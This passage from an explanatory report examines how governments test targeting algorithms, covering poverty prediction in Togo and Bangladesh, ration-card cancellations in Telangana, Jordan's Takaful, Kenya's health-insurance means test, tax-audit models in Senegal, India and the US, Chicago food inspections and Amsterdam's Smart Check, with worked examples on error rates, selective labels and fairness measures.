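The 53% also leaves out everyone without a phone. In the 2018–19 survey, 65% of people had one. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women did. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for the others. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that comparison covers only households with phone records.

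Other steps excluded people as well. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of them succeeded, after four tries on average. If poor people signed up at the same rates as others, and the model identified 47% of those who registered, the programme reached only about 14% of poor voters (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). The figure is rough because the steps may overlap, but it suggests that better publicity and simpler registration could have helped at least as much as a better model.

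*Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that by August 2021 people had registered 485,977 SIM cards for the extended programme, and 49,083 registrations met its criteria. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) shows that the phone model was more accurate in some regions than in others, so a single national error rate can obscure poor performance in a particular region.

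Precision also fell by 10–14% when the model or phone records were about 18 months old, which cancelled most of the advantage over choosing by district. A government that reused the 2020 model in 2022 without a new survey could not have relied on the 2020 results.

### A three-way comparison in Bangladesh

The fullest later test took place in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh where GiveDirectly was paying about $300 each to the poorest 21% of households. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) measured the consumption of 5,006 households and compared how well a proxy means test, a phone model and residents' rankings found the poorest. They built the first two on three-quarters of the households and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. For the rankings, 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods met and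 ranked their neighbours.

The proxy means test missed 48% of the poor, the phone model 68% and the residents 74%. A lottery would have missed 79%. The phone model did much worse than in Togo, where it came closer to the proxy means test. One likely reason is that households in a single district resemble each other more than households across a country do. Another is that the Togo test left out households without phone records, while the Bangladesh test ranked them last. Only 4% of the Bangladeshi households had no phone, and those households were no poorer than the rest.

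A proxy means test in a real program would probably do somewhat worse than the one in this comparison, because the researchers chose the most accurate statistical method and left in questions that applicants could easily answer falsely to get money.

### Known errors of proxy means tests

High exclusion errors are normal for these formulas. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency that found rates of 44% to 71% in four countries.

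Part of the problem is that most proxy means tests use linear regression, whose predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do. The tests therefore overestimate the consumption of poor households and underestimate that of rich ones, even if their predictions are correct on average. If a formula explains 46% of the variation in the logarithm of consumption, a household's predicted distance from the average on that scale is typically 46% of its true distance. A household that consumes half the average amount is then predicted to consume about 73% of the average (0.5 to the power of 0.46), which is 45% too high. One that consumes twice the average is predicted to consume about 138% of it, which is 31% too low.

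Targeting errors grow with time. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used surveys from four African countries over ten years and found that error rates averaged 42.4% with fresh data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update every five to eight years, by which time the rate would be 51% to 56%. About three-quarters of the increase came from out-of-date facts about households and the rest from out-of-date weights in the formula, so recalculating the weights alone would leave most of it in place. The paper recommends updating both every one to three years. Georgia tests the formula for its main anti-poverty benefit against household surveys every year, according to the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*.

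### Community ranking and universal payment

Neighbours may know things that a formula cannot capture, such as a recent illness or a son who has stopped sending money. In Bangladesh, residents were more likely than the formula to pick widows and widowers. The organisers had asked them to pick the households with the lowest social and economic status, so some choices counted as errors against a consumption survey may have been deliberate and reasonable.

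Community rankings may stay accurate for longer than proxy means tests. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that a proxy means test in Burkina Faso was 14% more accurate than community ranking at first, but that community ranking was later the more accurate of the two. Benefits often arrive long after selection, so a survey on the day of selection can favour the wrong method. A fair comparison would require interviewing the same households again a year or two later.

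Human Rights Watch favours paying benefits to everyone in a broad group, such as children or older people, which avoids ranking people by poverty. Its report *Automated Neglect* (2023) cites an estimate that a modest package of child, disability and old-age benefits in Jordan would cost less than 1% of national income in its first year, rising to slightly above 2% by 2035.

Arguments for targeting usually assume a fixed budget. In Togo, sharing $4 million among all 154,238 registrants would have given each person $26, compared with about $89 each if only the poorest 29% were paid. In simulations that counted a dollar as worth more to a poorer person, Aiken and colleagues found that every targeting method they tried did more good than paying everyone, provided the programme set the right number of recipients. The disagreement over targeting is therefore partly about whether the budget can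 grow. Governments can use a survey to measure how many poor people each option reaches, but not to decide how much to spend.

### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

Some governments have used automated selection with little field testing. In 2016, the southern Indian state of Telangana introduced Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from several government databases into a profile of each person. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials deciding who should get subsidised grain still had to verify applicants in person, but could overrule the system only by giving reasons and evidence.

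Households that already had a ration card fared worse. The state told the High Court that it had cancelled 1,861,171 cards since 2014, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*. That total includes duplicate cards and starts two years before Samagra Vedika, so it doesn't measure the algorithm's decisions alone. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) considered a complaint that cardholders had received no hearing, and ordered the state to carry out field checks on every cancelled card.

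The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes people who lost food or a pension because of false records. In November 2023 the High Court ruled that two women who had sued were eligible for food, but they still had to wait for new cards. The company that runs the system did not answer the reporters' questions. By January 2024 the state was using the same technology to assess applications for new cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

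These cases show that false cancellations happened, but not how common they were. Even a 5% error rate would mean that about 93,000 households lost their cards by mistake. To measure the rate, the state could have visited a few hundred randomly chosen households on the cancellation list while they were still receiving grain. Checking whether a man is alive or a family owns a car does not take a three-hour interview. The state would also have needed to sample households without cards to find poor families it had never enrolled.

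### Jordan's Takaful

Jordan's Takaful programme pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). The country's National Aid Fund first checks whether applicants meet basic conditions, such as living below the poverty line. It then ranks those who do with a 57-indicator formula, and pays the households ranked poorest until the places run out. In 2022 more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so the fund would have refused most of them however good its ranking was.

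Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 people or families who had applied for Takaful, along with officials, shopkeepers and others. It found several reasons to doubt the ranking:

- Higher electricity use counts against a family, although poor families often live in badly insulated homes.
- A car less than five years old leads to automatic exclusion, and an older one lowers a family's priority even if the family needs it to fetch water.
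- A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children counts as a household of one.
- Applicants could not declare expenses far above their income, so some changed the figures to get the form accepted.

The aid fund replied that no single indicator disqualifies anyone, apart from a few automatic exclusions. It confirmed the limit on expenses, which it had introduced because many applicants claimed high costs and no income. It would not publish all the indicators or their weights. The World Bank, which helped to pay for the programme, called it one of the most redistributive and cost-effective in Jordan. The Bank was also evaluating the formula with the fund and expected to release the results in July 2023.

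The interviews identify plausible faults but cannot show how many families each one affects. Jordan's 2017–18 household expenditure survey could have provided an estimate. The fund already used an expenditure survey to set the weights for different regions. It could have run the whole formula on the surveyed households and compared the ranking with their consumption, first with the electricity indicator and then without it. For families with foreign members, it could have counted everyone in the home and checked how many places each family moved up in the ranking. Checking the distorted expense figures would require interviewers to separately revisit a sample of applicants and ask again about spending and debt.

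### Kenya's health insurance contributions

Since October 2024, Kenya's Social Health Authority has used a proxy means test to set health insurance contributions for people outside formal employment. The test estimates income from 43 facts about each household, using a formula based on a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. People pay 2.75% of their estimated income, so an overestimate can make a poor family's insurance unaffordable.

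The authority hired the consultancy IDinsight to test this tool before launch. IDinsight found the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and warned that the 2021 data were out of date, but the government launched the tool anyway. According to Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, the consultants had recommended managing the risks in the short term instead of trying to make the model more accurate.

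Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian later rebuilt the formula using the survey data and the list of variables, which they obtained after a complaint to the ombudsman. They fitted the formula to 80% of the households and tested it on the other 20%. It overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60% of the richest. It placed 39% of households in the poorest two-fifths above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter above that quarter. Poor households with electricity or an educated head were especially likely to be rated better off than they were. One elderly couple who sometimes skipped meals would have paid more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they owned a radio and had a covered toilet.

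The journalists did not have the authority's exact weights, so the real error rates may differ somewhat. They also tested the consultants' proposed replacement, which first sorts households into broad income groups. It placed 47% of households in the correct income band, compared with 54% for the original.

The authority replied that 92% of assessed informal households were asked for 850 shillings a month or less, according to Citizen Digital's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the share of households in each payment band could be right even if the tool put the wrong households in them. A family that should pay 400 shillings could still be asked for 850. The authority also promised to keep refining the tool, and Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* reports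 that the deputy president promised a review.

Court cases about the authority continue. In June 2026 a judge transferred a constitutional petition to a Nairobi court that was already hearing similar cases (Capital News, *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division*, 2026). In November the High Court struck down a 2% fee for the authority's information system because the public had not been properly consulted, but gave the government 120 days to correct this (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). The ruling did not concern the means test.

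The survey that exposes the fault already existed, so the authority could have set aside a fifth of the 2021 households and made the same comparison before sending out any bills. A smaller new survey would have shown how much had changed by 2024. It should have included people who had already registered, because they filled in the form themselves and may have answered differently from people speaking to an interviewer.

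### What a survey costs

In Bangladesh, the consumption survey of about 5,000 households cost $46,600, or a little over $9 per household. The total was just under 1% of the cash programme's budget of roughly $5 million. The same interviews supplied the data for building the proxy means test and the phone model, and the reference answers for testing them.

A proxy means test requires a short interview with every household, which brought its total cost to $177,900, including the survey. The phone model needed only the survey, which left $236 for each recipient instead of $229. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the proxy means test would still have achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect targeting, compared with 45.1% for the phone model. In Togo, where a similar budget had to cover twice as many households, the phone model did slightly better, with 68.1% compared with 65.7%. Their total for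 screening in Togo implies a cost of $1.25 per household, but they give the local cost as $4, which would increase the phone model's lead.

Surveys often cost more than the one in Bangladesh. The same paper cites costs of about $50 to $500 per household for national consumption surveys. At $50, interviewing 5,000 households would cost $250,000, or 5% of a $5 million programme's budget. At $500, it would cost half the budget, and a programme that small would have to interview fewer people or use a survey the statistics office had already done. Government cash programmes in Bangladesh typically have budgets of $10 million to $300 million. The $250,000 survey would take up 0.25% of a $100 million budget.

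## Inspections as the check in tax and licensing

In tax and licensing, the finding of an inspector or tax auditor often serves as the reference answer for testing an AI tool, because someone has to visit to find out whether a registered company exists or a restaurant keeps its meat cold. A household survey, by contrast, can measure what a family consumes. Many tax offices now have AI tools to test against such findings. In a survey described in the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, 80% of tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so.

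An inspector who finds an empty plot at a company's registered address has good evidence that no business trades there. A full tax audit takes far more work. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes audits in Senegal in which teams of inspectors can spend several weeks at a firm's premises and keep asking for documents for up to a year. The inspectors then send the firm a list of irregularities and give it 30 days to reply before they confirm the bill. The confirmed figure is a better reference answer than the initial findings because it takes the firm's reply into account. But the law treats silence as agreement, so some bills may have been confirmed only because the firm did not reply.

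Few agencies can afford to inspect thousands of randomly chosen cases. The result of an inspection also depends on the inspector, sometimes more than expected.

### How much depends on the official

Property owners in Dakar, Senegal, pay tax on the annual rent that their property earns or could earn. Records of rents and sales are scarce, so officials used to visit properties and estimate their value. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared this method with a formula during a property census between 2021 and 2023. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 properties, into two groups. Officials valued properties by their own judgement in one group, while in the other a formula calculated the value from satellite images and the features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also tried a formula that used no information from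 the officials.

Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties, or about one in eighteen, to provide the reference answer. The government wanted assessors to value them all but could not afford it. Compared with the officials' valuations, the first formula reduced the average gap from the assessors' values by 45%, and the formula without the officials' information reduced it by 56%. Where officials used their own judgement, 34% of the variation in the gap depended on which official made the valuation. Officials undervalued expensive properties the most, so owners in the top fifth faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Under the tax code, the rates would have been 8.6% and 4.4%, respectively.

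To test whether officials had undervalued expensive houses in return for bribes, Knebelmann and colleagues asked them to value properties from photographs, when they had nothing to gain from the result. The officials undervalued the expensive properties, as they had in the field. They also valued the same property 31% lower when told that its owner was retired. The researchers conclude that the officials lacked knowledge of the market and were not colluding with owners.

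The formula that used the officials' information fitted the assessors' values better during development but did worse in the field, because officials entered some of the features incorrectly. If it had been tested only on clean data, it would have wrongly appeared to be the better formula.

Only one assessor valued each property, so the study cannot show how much assessors would have disagreed. The formulas were also built from the assessors' valuations, which could have made the comparison unfair to the officials. The researchers therefore tested the formulas on properties that had not been used to build them, and rebuilt the formulas using values from a separate survey. The formulas still did better overall, though officials were less likely to overvalue the cheapest properties.

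### Bogus firms in India

Under a value added tax, a firm pays the state the tax on its sales minus the tax it has already paid to suppliers. Bogus firms, which exist only on paper, sell fake receipts that let buyers overstate the tax they have paid to suppliers. At a tax rate of 10%, a fake receipt for purchases of 600,000 rupees saves the buyer 60,000 rupees.

Indian tax officials document bogus firms by visiting them, but had the resources to do this only sporadically, according to *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, a project plan from the International Centre for Tax and Development. Past records therefore suffered from selective labels, meaning that they showed the true status of only some firms. *Who's bogus?* (2018), which built a model from tax returns in Delhi, had to treat the status of every firm that officials had never caught as unknown.

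*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) tested a model in the field. The researchers trained it on several years of tax returns from an Indian state, and inspectors then visited firms it had flagged as suspicious. The model accurately identified non-existent firms both in past data and in these visits. The researchers also left a randomly selected group of firms uninspected for comparison. The inspections did not significantly increase either the cancellation of fraudulent registrations or the recovery of tax.

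An invented example shows how an accurate model can make so little difference. Suppose a model flags 400 firms, and the department inspects a random 200 of them. It finds that 120 do not exist, a hit rate (the precision among the cases visited) of 60%. A year later it has cancelled the registrations of 50 of the inspected firms, but also of 45 of the 200 it did not inspect, because its ordinary procedures caught them anyway. The 200 visits led to only five extra cancellations. With groups of this size, the 95% range for the effect runs from 12 fewer cancellations to 22 more, so the department could not rule out either no effect or a worthwhile gain.

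Barwahwala and colleagues attribute the result to selection bias and to difficulty fitting the model into the department's existing systems. The International Growth Centre says the model learned from proxy labels that did not closely match violations the department could legally act on. It adds that workflow problems and limited resources prevented audit teams from following up. A better score would not have fixed those problems. If the department had looked only at the hit rate, it would probably have judged the model a success and expanded it.

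### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

The Indian test measured what happened after a model chose the cases. An experiment with Senegal's tax authority compared a model's choices with those of inspectors, who had previously selected every tax audit. Bachas (2018) explains in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that inspectors can use knowledge that is in no database, but their freedom to choose also leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption.

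From 2018, inspectors chose half of the full audits, and the other half were selected using a risk score. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, Bachas and colleagues selected 10% to 20% at random. Inspectors chose half of the rest, and the other half were selected using the risk score. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres. The researchers also put each inspector's cases in random order, but could not make the inspectors follow it.

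The score was a transparent formula with ten indicators, each worth a number of points. Four flagged discrepancies, such as sales lower than a firm's customs records implied, and six flagged anomalies, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms had. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because a low margin might only mean a bad year. They did not use machine learning, partly because there were too few digital records of past audits.

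Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, report that audits selected by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

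The size of the difference is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The 2022 draft, which had outcomes for only some of the audits, found similar evasion rates for the two methods. A government that stopped the experiment then might have concluded that it made little difference who chose the cases.

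Inspectors chose bigger firms, with declared turnover 53% higher on average. When two firms evade the same share of their turnover, the larger one owes more tax, so this difference alone would favour the inspectors. The score also depended on outside records, such as customs data, which existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, audits chosen using the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors where those records existed, and less likely where they did not.

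Inspectors' effort may also explain part of the result. The case list marked the cases they had not chosen as "New methods", so they may have worked harder on their own choices. If they did, the result reflects their attitude to the score as well as the quality of the score. The randomly selected desk audits had the same mark, so inspectors could not tell them from the ones the score selected. Comparing those two groups is therefore a fairer test of whether the score is better than random selection.

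A tester should count every case that each method selected, including those that inspectors never audited. Suppose inspectors and an algorithm each choose 100 cases. The inspectors audit 60 of their own choices and 43 of the algorithm's, and the completed audits in both groups find an average of 1 million francs each. The two methods would look equal if the tester compared only completed audits, although the inspectors' choices brought in 60 million francs and the algorithm's brought in 43 million.

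The two Senegalese studies reached opposite conclusions about algorithms. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that they had assessors' valuations to calibrate their formula with, whereas the tax-audit researchers had no measure of the evasion their score was supposed to detect.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service's National Research Program selects roughly 15,000 tax returns a year at random and examines them almost line by line, while an ordinary tax audit covers only specific issues. The agency uses the results to train its risk score and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, it uses ordinary audits for neither purpose. The paper cites an estimate of $441 billion for the gap.

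These audits are expensive and burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Their number has been falling, and the agency is under pressure to reduce it further. The audits also miss some evasion, since even in a line-by-line check an auditor can miss money that a wealthy taxpayer has hidden well. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, cite earlier research showing that the programme understates evasion by people with high incomes.

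Countries without such a programme can try to learn from their ordinary audits. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues did this with the tax returns of Italian sole traders in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The International Growth Centre writes that the replacement "raised" detected evasion, but the figure is an estimate from completed audits, and no tax office had used the algorithm's list. In Senegal, inspectors did not carry out many of the audits that an algorithm had chosen, which an estimate of this kind would not have predicted.

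### Raising revenue and measuring evasion together

The American agency runs its random audits and its revenue-raising audits separately. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* proposes a method, adaptive bin sampling, that would use one set of audits for both purposes:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The agency can audit a few of the highest-scoring returns automatically.
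2. The method rescales the predictions without changing their order. A setting determines how strongly it favours high-risk returns.
3. It groups returns with similar rescaled scores into bins.
4. It draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then picks a return at random from that bin. It repeats this until the audit budget runs out.
5. To estimate total evasion, it gives more weight to returns that had a lower chance of selection, as in the stratified samples described earlier.

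Suppose there are 6,000 low-risk returns, 3,000 medium-risk ones and 1,000 high-risk ones, and the method draws from these bins 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Any particular high-risk return is then 36 times as likely to be drawn as a low-risk one. But each low-risk return still has a known chance of being drawn, so the agency can estimate how much tax similar taxpayers fail to pay.

The researchers tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a method could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late, as a real tax office would. They ran every method on 20 subsets of the data. The table shows the total amount found, the share of audits that found less than $200, and how well each method estimated average under-reporting.

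| How the 600 returns were chosen | Tax found | Found under $200 | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same returns, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
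| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

All the methods except fully random sampling raised similar amounts of tax, within the margin of error. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave a badly biased estimate of evasion, and choosing just 10% at random cut that bias by more than half. The steadier version of adaptive bins found 3.2 times as much tax as random selection, but the standard deviation of its estimate's percentage error across the 20 subsets was 1.7 times as large.

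The paper argues that public agencies need unbiased estimates, but in this simulation the unbiased estimates were less accurate. The steadier adaptive-bin estimate was typically off by about 25%, while the model's estimate with a 10% random share was typically off by about 10%, even counting its bias. The case for adaptive bins is stronger with a larger budget. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, their spread would fall to roughly a fifth, or about 5%, while the model's bias might not shrink. A small tax office that can carry out only a few hundred audits might reasonably accept some bias, provided it reserves a random share of audits to detect it.

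The simulation used completed audits, so every return that a method chose already had an audit result. It could not show whether auditors would have worked as hard on a return chosen by lottery as on one that looked suspicious.

### Which taxpayers the model selects

Random audits can also show whether a model selects the right people to audit. Black and colleagues used about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare who under-reported with who was selected for ordinary audits. Both the share of people who under-reported by at least $200 and the average amount rose with income. Yet in 2014 the tax agency audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

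A more accurate model did not necessarily correct this. When the researchers replaced a simple model with a more flexible one that predicted whether a return contained an error, accuracy improved but audits shifted from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. When they predicted the amount of the error instead, audits shifted strongly towards high-income taxpayers and revenue rose. Standard techniques for making algorithms fairer narrowed some of the differences between income groups but sharply reduced revenue.

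What a model predicts can change whom it ranks first for audit. In a hypothetical example, Ann has an 80% chance of owing an extra $500, and Bill has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts errors would rank Ann first, but one that predicts amounts would rank Bill first, because auditing him would bring in $8,000 on average, compared with $400 for Ann.

The cost of each audit can reverse the order again. Suppose the agency can audit Ann by post for $20 but has to send an expert to Bill for $1,000. It would then recover $20 for every dollar spent on Ann and $8 for every dollar spent on Bill. Black and colleagues found that choosing audits purely by return on the agency's costs focused them almost entirely on people with lower incomes. Those costs include only the auditor's time. The agency could audit 50 people like Ann for the $1,000 it spends on Bill, and the calculation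 would leave out the trouble caused to all 50.

### Chicago's food inspections

In licensing, the best-known example is the model Chicago built in 2014 for choosing which restaurants and food shops to inspect first. The city has more than 15,000 food businesses and only a few dozen inspectors. The model predicted critical violations, the most serious kind, from information such as past violations, the time since the last inspection and burglaries nearby.

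The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. Inspectors had made these visits in their usual order, and analysts later reordered them by the model's predicted risk, highest first. Inspectors had found critical violations at 258 businesses, 141 of them (55%) in the first half of the period. In the model's order, 178 (69%) would have come in the first half. The city reported that inspectors would have found critical violations about seven and a half days sooner on average.

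The rearrangement could not reveal any new violations, because it used the same inspections. It also assumed that each inspection would have had the same result on a different day. This assumption is reasonable for a missing sink, but less so for a fridge that broke down that morning.

A bigger problem was that the model also used information about who would carry out the inspection. It grouped inspectors by how often they had reported critical violations. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2022), Singh, Shah and colleagues reanalysed the model and found that it treated inspections unequally depending on the inspector. As a result, some parts of the city benefited more than others from earlier detection. Changing how the city used the scores to schedule visits gave better results than retraining the model.

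Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 equally clean restaurants. The strict one reports a critical violation at 30 and the lenient one at 5. In a random order, about half of the 35 violations would come in the first 100 visits. A model using only the inspectors' names, and no information about the restaurants, would schedule all the strict inspector's visits first and so place 30 of the 35 violations, or 86%, in the first half. The city could not follow that schedule, since both inspectors work every day.

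*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent field pilot, in which a city inspections department gave its inspectors recommendations from a simple algorithm and a more sophisticated one. Both predicted violations considerably better than the existing approach, but inspectors often overrode the recommendations, so decisions did not improve.

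### Designing an inspection test

An agency that can make 1,000 visits a year could have the tool choose 450 cases, have its inspectors choose 450, and draw the remaining 100 at random. If the tool and the inspectors choose the same case, one visit should count towards both results. In Senegal, the researchers credited such cases to the inspectors and gave the algorithm its next-highest choice, which would have biased the comparison against the algorithm if there had been many of them.

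The agency should then combine the three lists, hide the reason for each selection and assign cases to inspectors at random within each area. Random assignment gives every inspector a similar mix of cases, so large differences in their findings reflect the inspectors rather than the cases. If the true violation rate is 16% and each inspector makes 100 visits, chance could easily produce rates from 9% to 23%. Rates of 5% for one inspector and 30% for another would be a reason to retrain the inspectors before judging the tool. For perhaps 50 cases, a second inspector should repeat the visit within a few days, without seeing the first report, to show how often two people disagree about the same kitchen.

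The random visits let the regulator estimate the base rate and find violations that both the tool and the inspectors would have missed. With 100 visits and a rate of 16%, the estimate is accurate to within about 7 percentage points, and combining three years of visits reduces this to about 4. A regulator with two inspectors might manage 30 random visits a year, which is too few to measure recall but enough to notice if a third of the supposedly safe businesses have serious violations.

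To find out whether the visits achieve anything, the agency also needs to leave some flagged cases to its normal procedures, as in the Indian test. It should not do this with a kitchen it has good reason to think is dangerous. But if the tool flags more cases than inspectors can visit, the agency has to leave some out anyway, and it can choose them by lottery.

Finally, the agency should follow each case from the visit to the legal decision, any appeal, and the money collected or the fault repaired. A large rise in the hit rate can come with a much smaller gain in the final result. The International Growth Centre reports that a customs algorithm in Paraguay appears to raise the share of inspected shipments found to involve fraud from 18% to 73%, while cutting full inspections by around 70%. At those rates, officials who used to find 18 frauds in 100 inspections would now find about 22 in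 30. They would catch roughly a fifth more fraud, even though the hit rate is about four times as high. The greater benefit may be to importers whose goods no longer wait for inspection.

A tax audit may change how much someone pays in future, but this effect appears only years later. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, estimate it in Pakistan, using years in which the tax authority chose whom to audit entirely at random. Their method selects taxpayers by the immediate revenue from an audit, its effect on later tax payments and its cost to the authority.

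## Silent trials, live pilots and rollout

A tool that does well on inspected cases can still fail once an office starts using it. New claims may differ from the inspected ones, and staff and claimants may react to the tool's output in unexpected ways. Agencies can look for these problems by introducing a tool in three stages.

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool scores real incoming cases while staff work as before, without seeing the scores. In the live pilot that follows, staff act on the tool's output in a limited number of cases. Rollout then extends this to the whole caseload.

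A silent trial shows how many current claims the tool would flag and whether the data reach it in the form it needs. It also gives the agency two independent assessments of each claim. Suppose that out of 1,600 claims the tool flags 150 and staff flag 112, with 60 on both lists. Investigating the 90 that only the tool flagged and the 52 that only staff flagged shows what the agency would gain and lose by switching from staff to the tool. The agency also has to check a random sample of the other 1,398 to estimate how many wrong claims both missed.

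A silent trial cannot show how staff will treat a flag or whether claimants will understand the letter that follows. A live pilot can show both, but it exposes people to the tool's mistakes. The agency can also lose an independent check on the tool, because staff who have seen a flag no longer judge the claim independently. It can keep a comparison by sending some randomly chosen claims through the old procedure. Other problems appear only at rollout, such as more calls than the phone line can handle or an error that affects one claimant in a thousand.

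None of the stages produces reference answers by itself, which is why the TNO researchers want a random check before any live pilot. Robodebt's pilots processed thousands of real cases without reference answers.

### What must not change between stages

The result of one stage applies to the next only if the procedure stays the same. An agency therefore needs to freeze more than the model:

- **Data:** the same sources, covering the same length of time.
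- **Threshold:** the same score for flagging a case. A small change can double the number of flags.
- **Staff:** people with the same training and experience, since they decide which flags to uphold.
- **Letters:** the same questions and deadlines. A longer form means fewer replies, and many agencies treat silence as proof of an error.
- **Checks:** the same steps for removing obvious mistakes before anyone contacts the claimant.

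If the agency has to change something, it should go back to a stage that can measure the effect. A retrained model needs another silent trial, while a new letter needs a small live pilot. The agency should also store each version of the model and its test data. Amsterdam tested a welfare model in both a silent trial and a live pilot, but later could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test cases.

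### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

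The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, age and nationality. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 was labelled "investigation-worthy".

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. Staff had chosen the training cases because they looked suspicious, so the labels were selective. The city also admitted that the "investigation-worthy" label was open to interpretation.

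To see why that difference matters, suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not. In training data where half of the cases deserve investigation, it flags 45% of all cases, and about 67% of those flags are correct. If only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, the same model flags 32% of all applications, and about 13% of those flags are correct. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags, but it needed data on ordinary applicants to know how far to raise it.

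### The silent trial

The city tested the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and decided whether each flag was right.

They gave it no such answer for the applications that the model passed. An unflagged application counted as a true negative if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it, and as a false negative only if someone had found that it deserved investigation. The count of false negatives therefore depended mostly on the ordinary screening that Smart Check was meant to improve on. If the model and the caseworkers both overlooked undeclared savings, the test counted the application as correctly passed.

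A random sample of a few hundred unflagged applications, mixed in with the flagged ones, would have filled this gap.

The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

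### Four measures of fairness

Whether a model is fair to two groups depends on which errors the tester counts and what they are divided by. Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
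| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's false discovery rate (100% minus precision) was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. The other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants.

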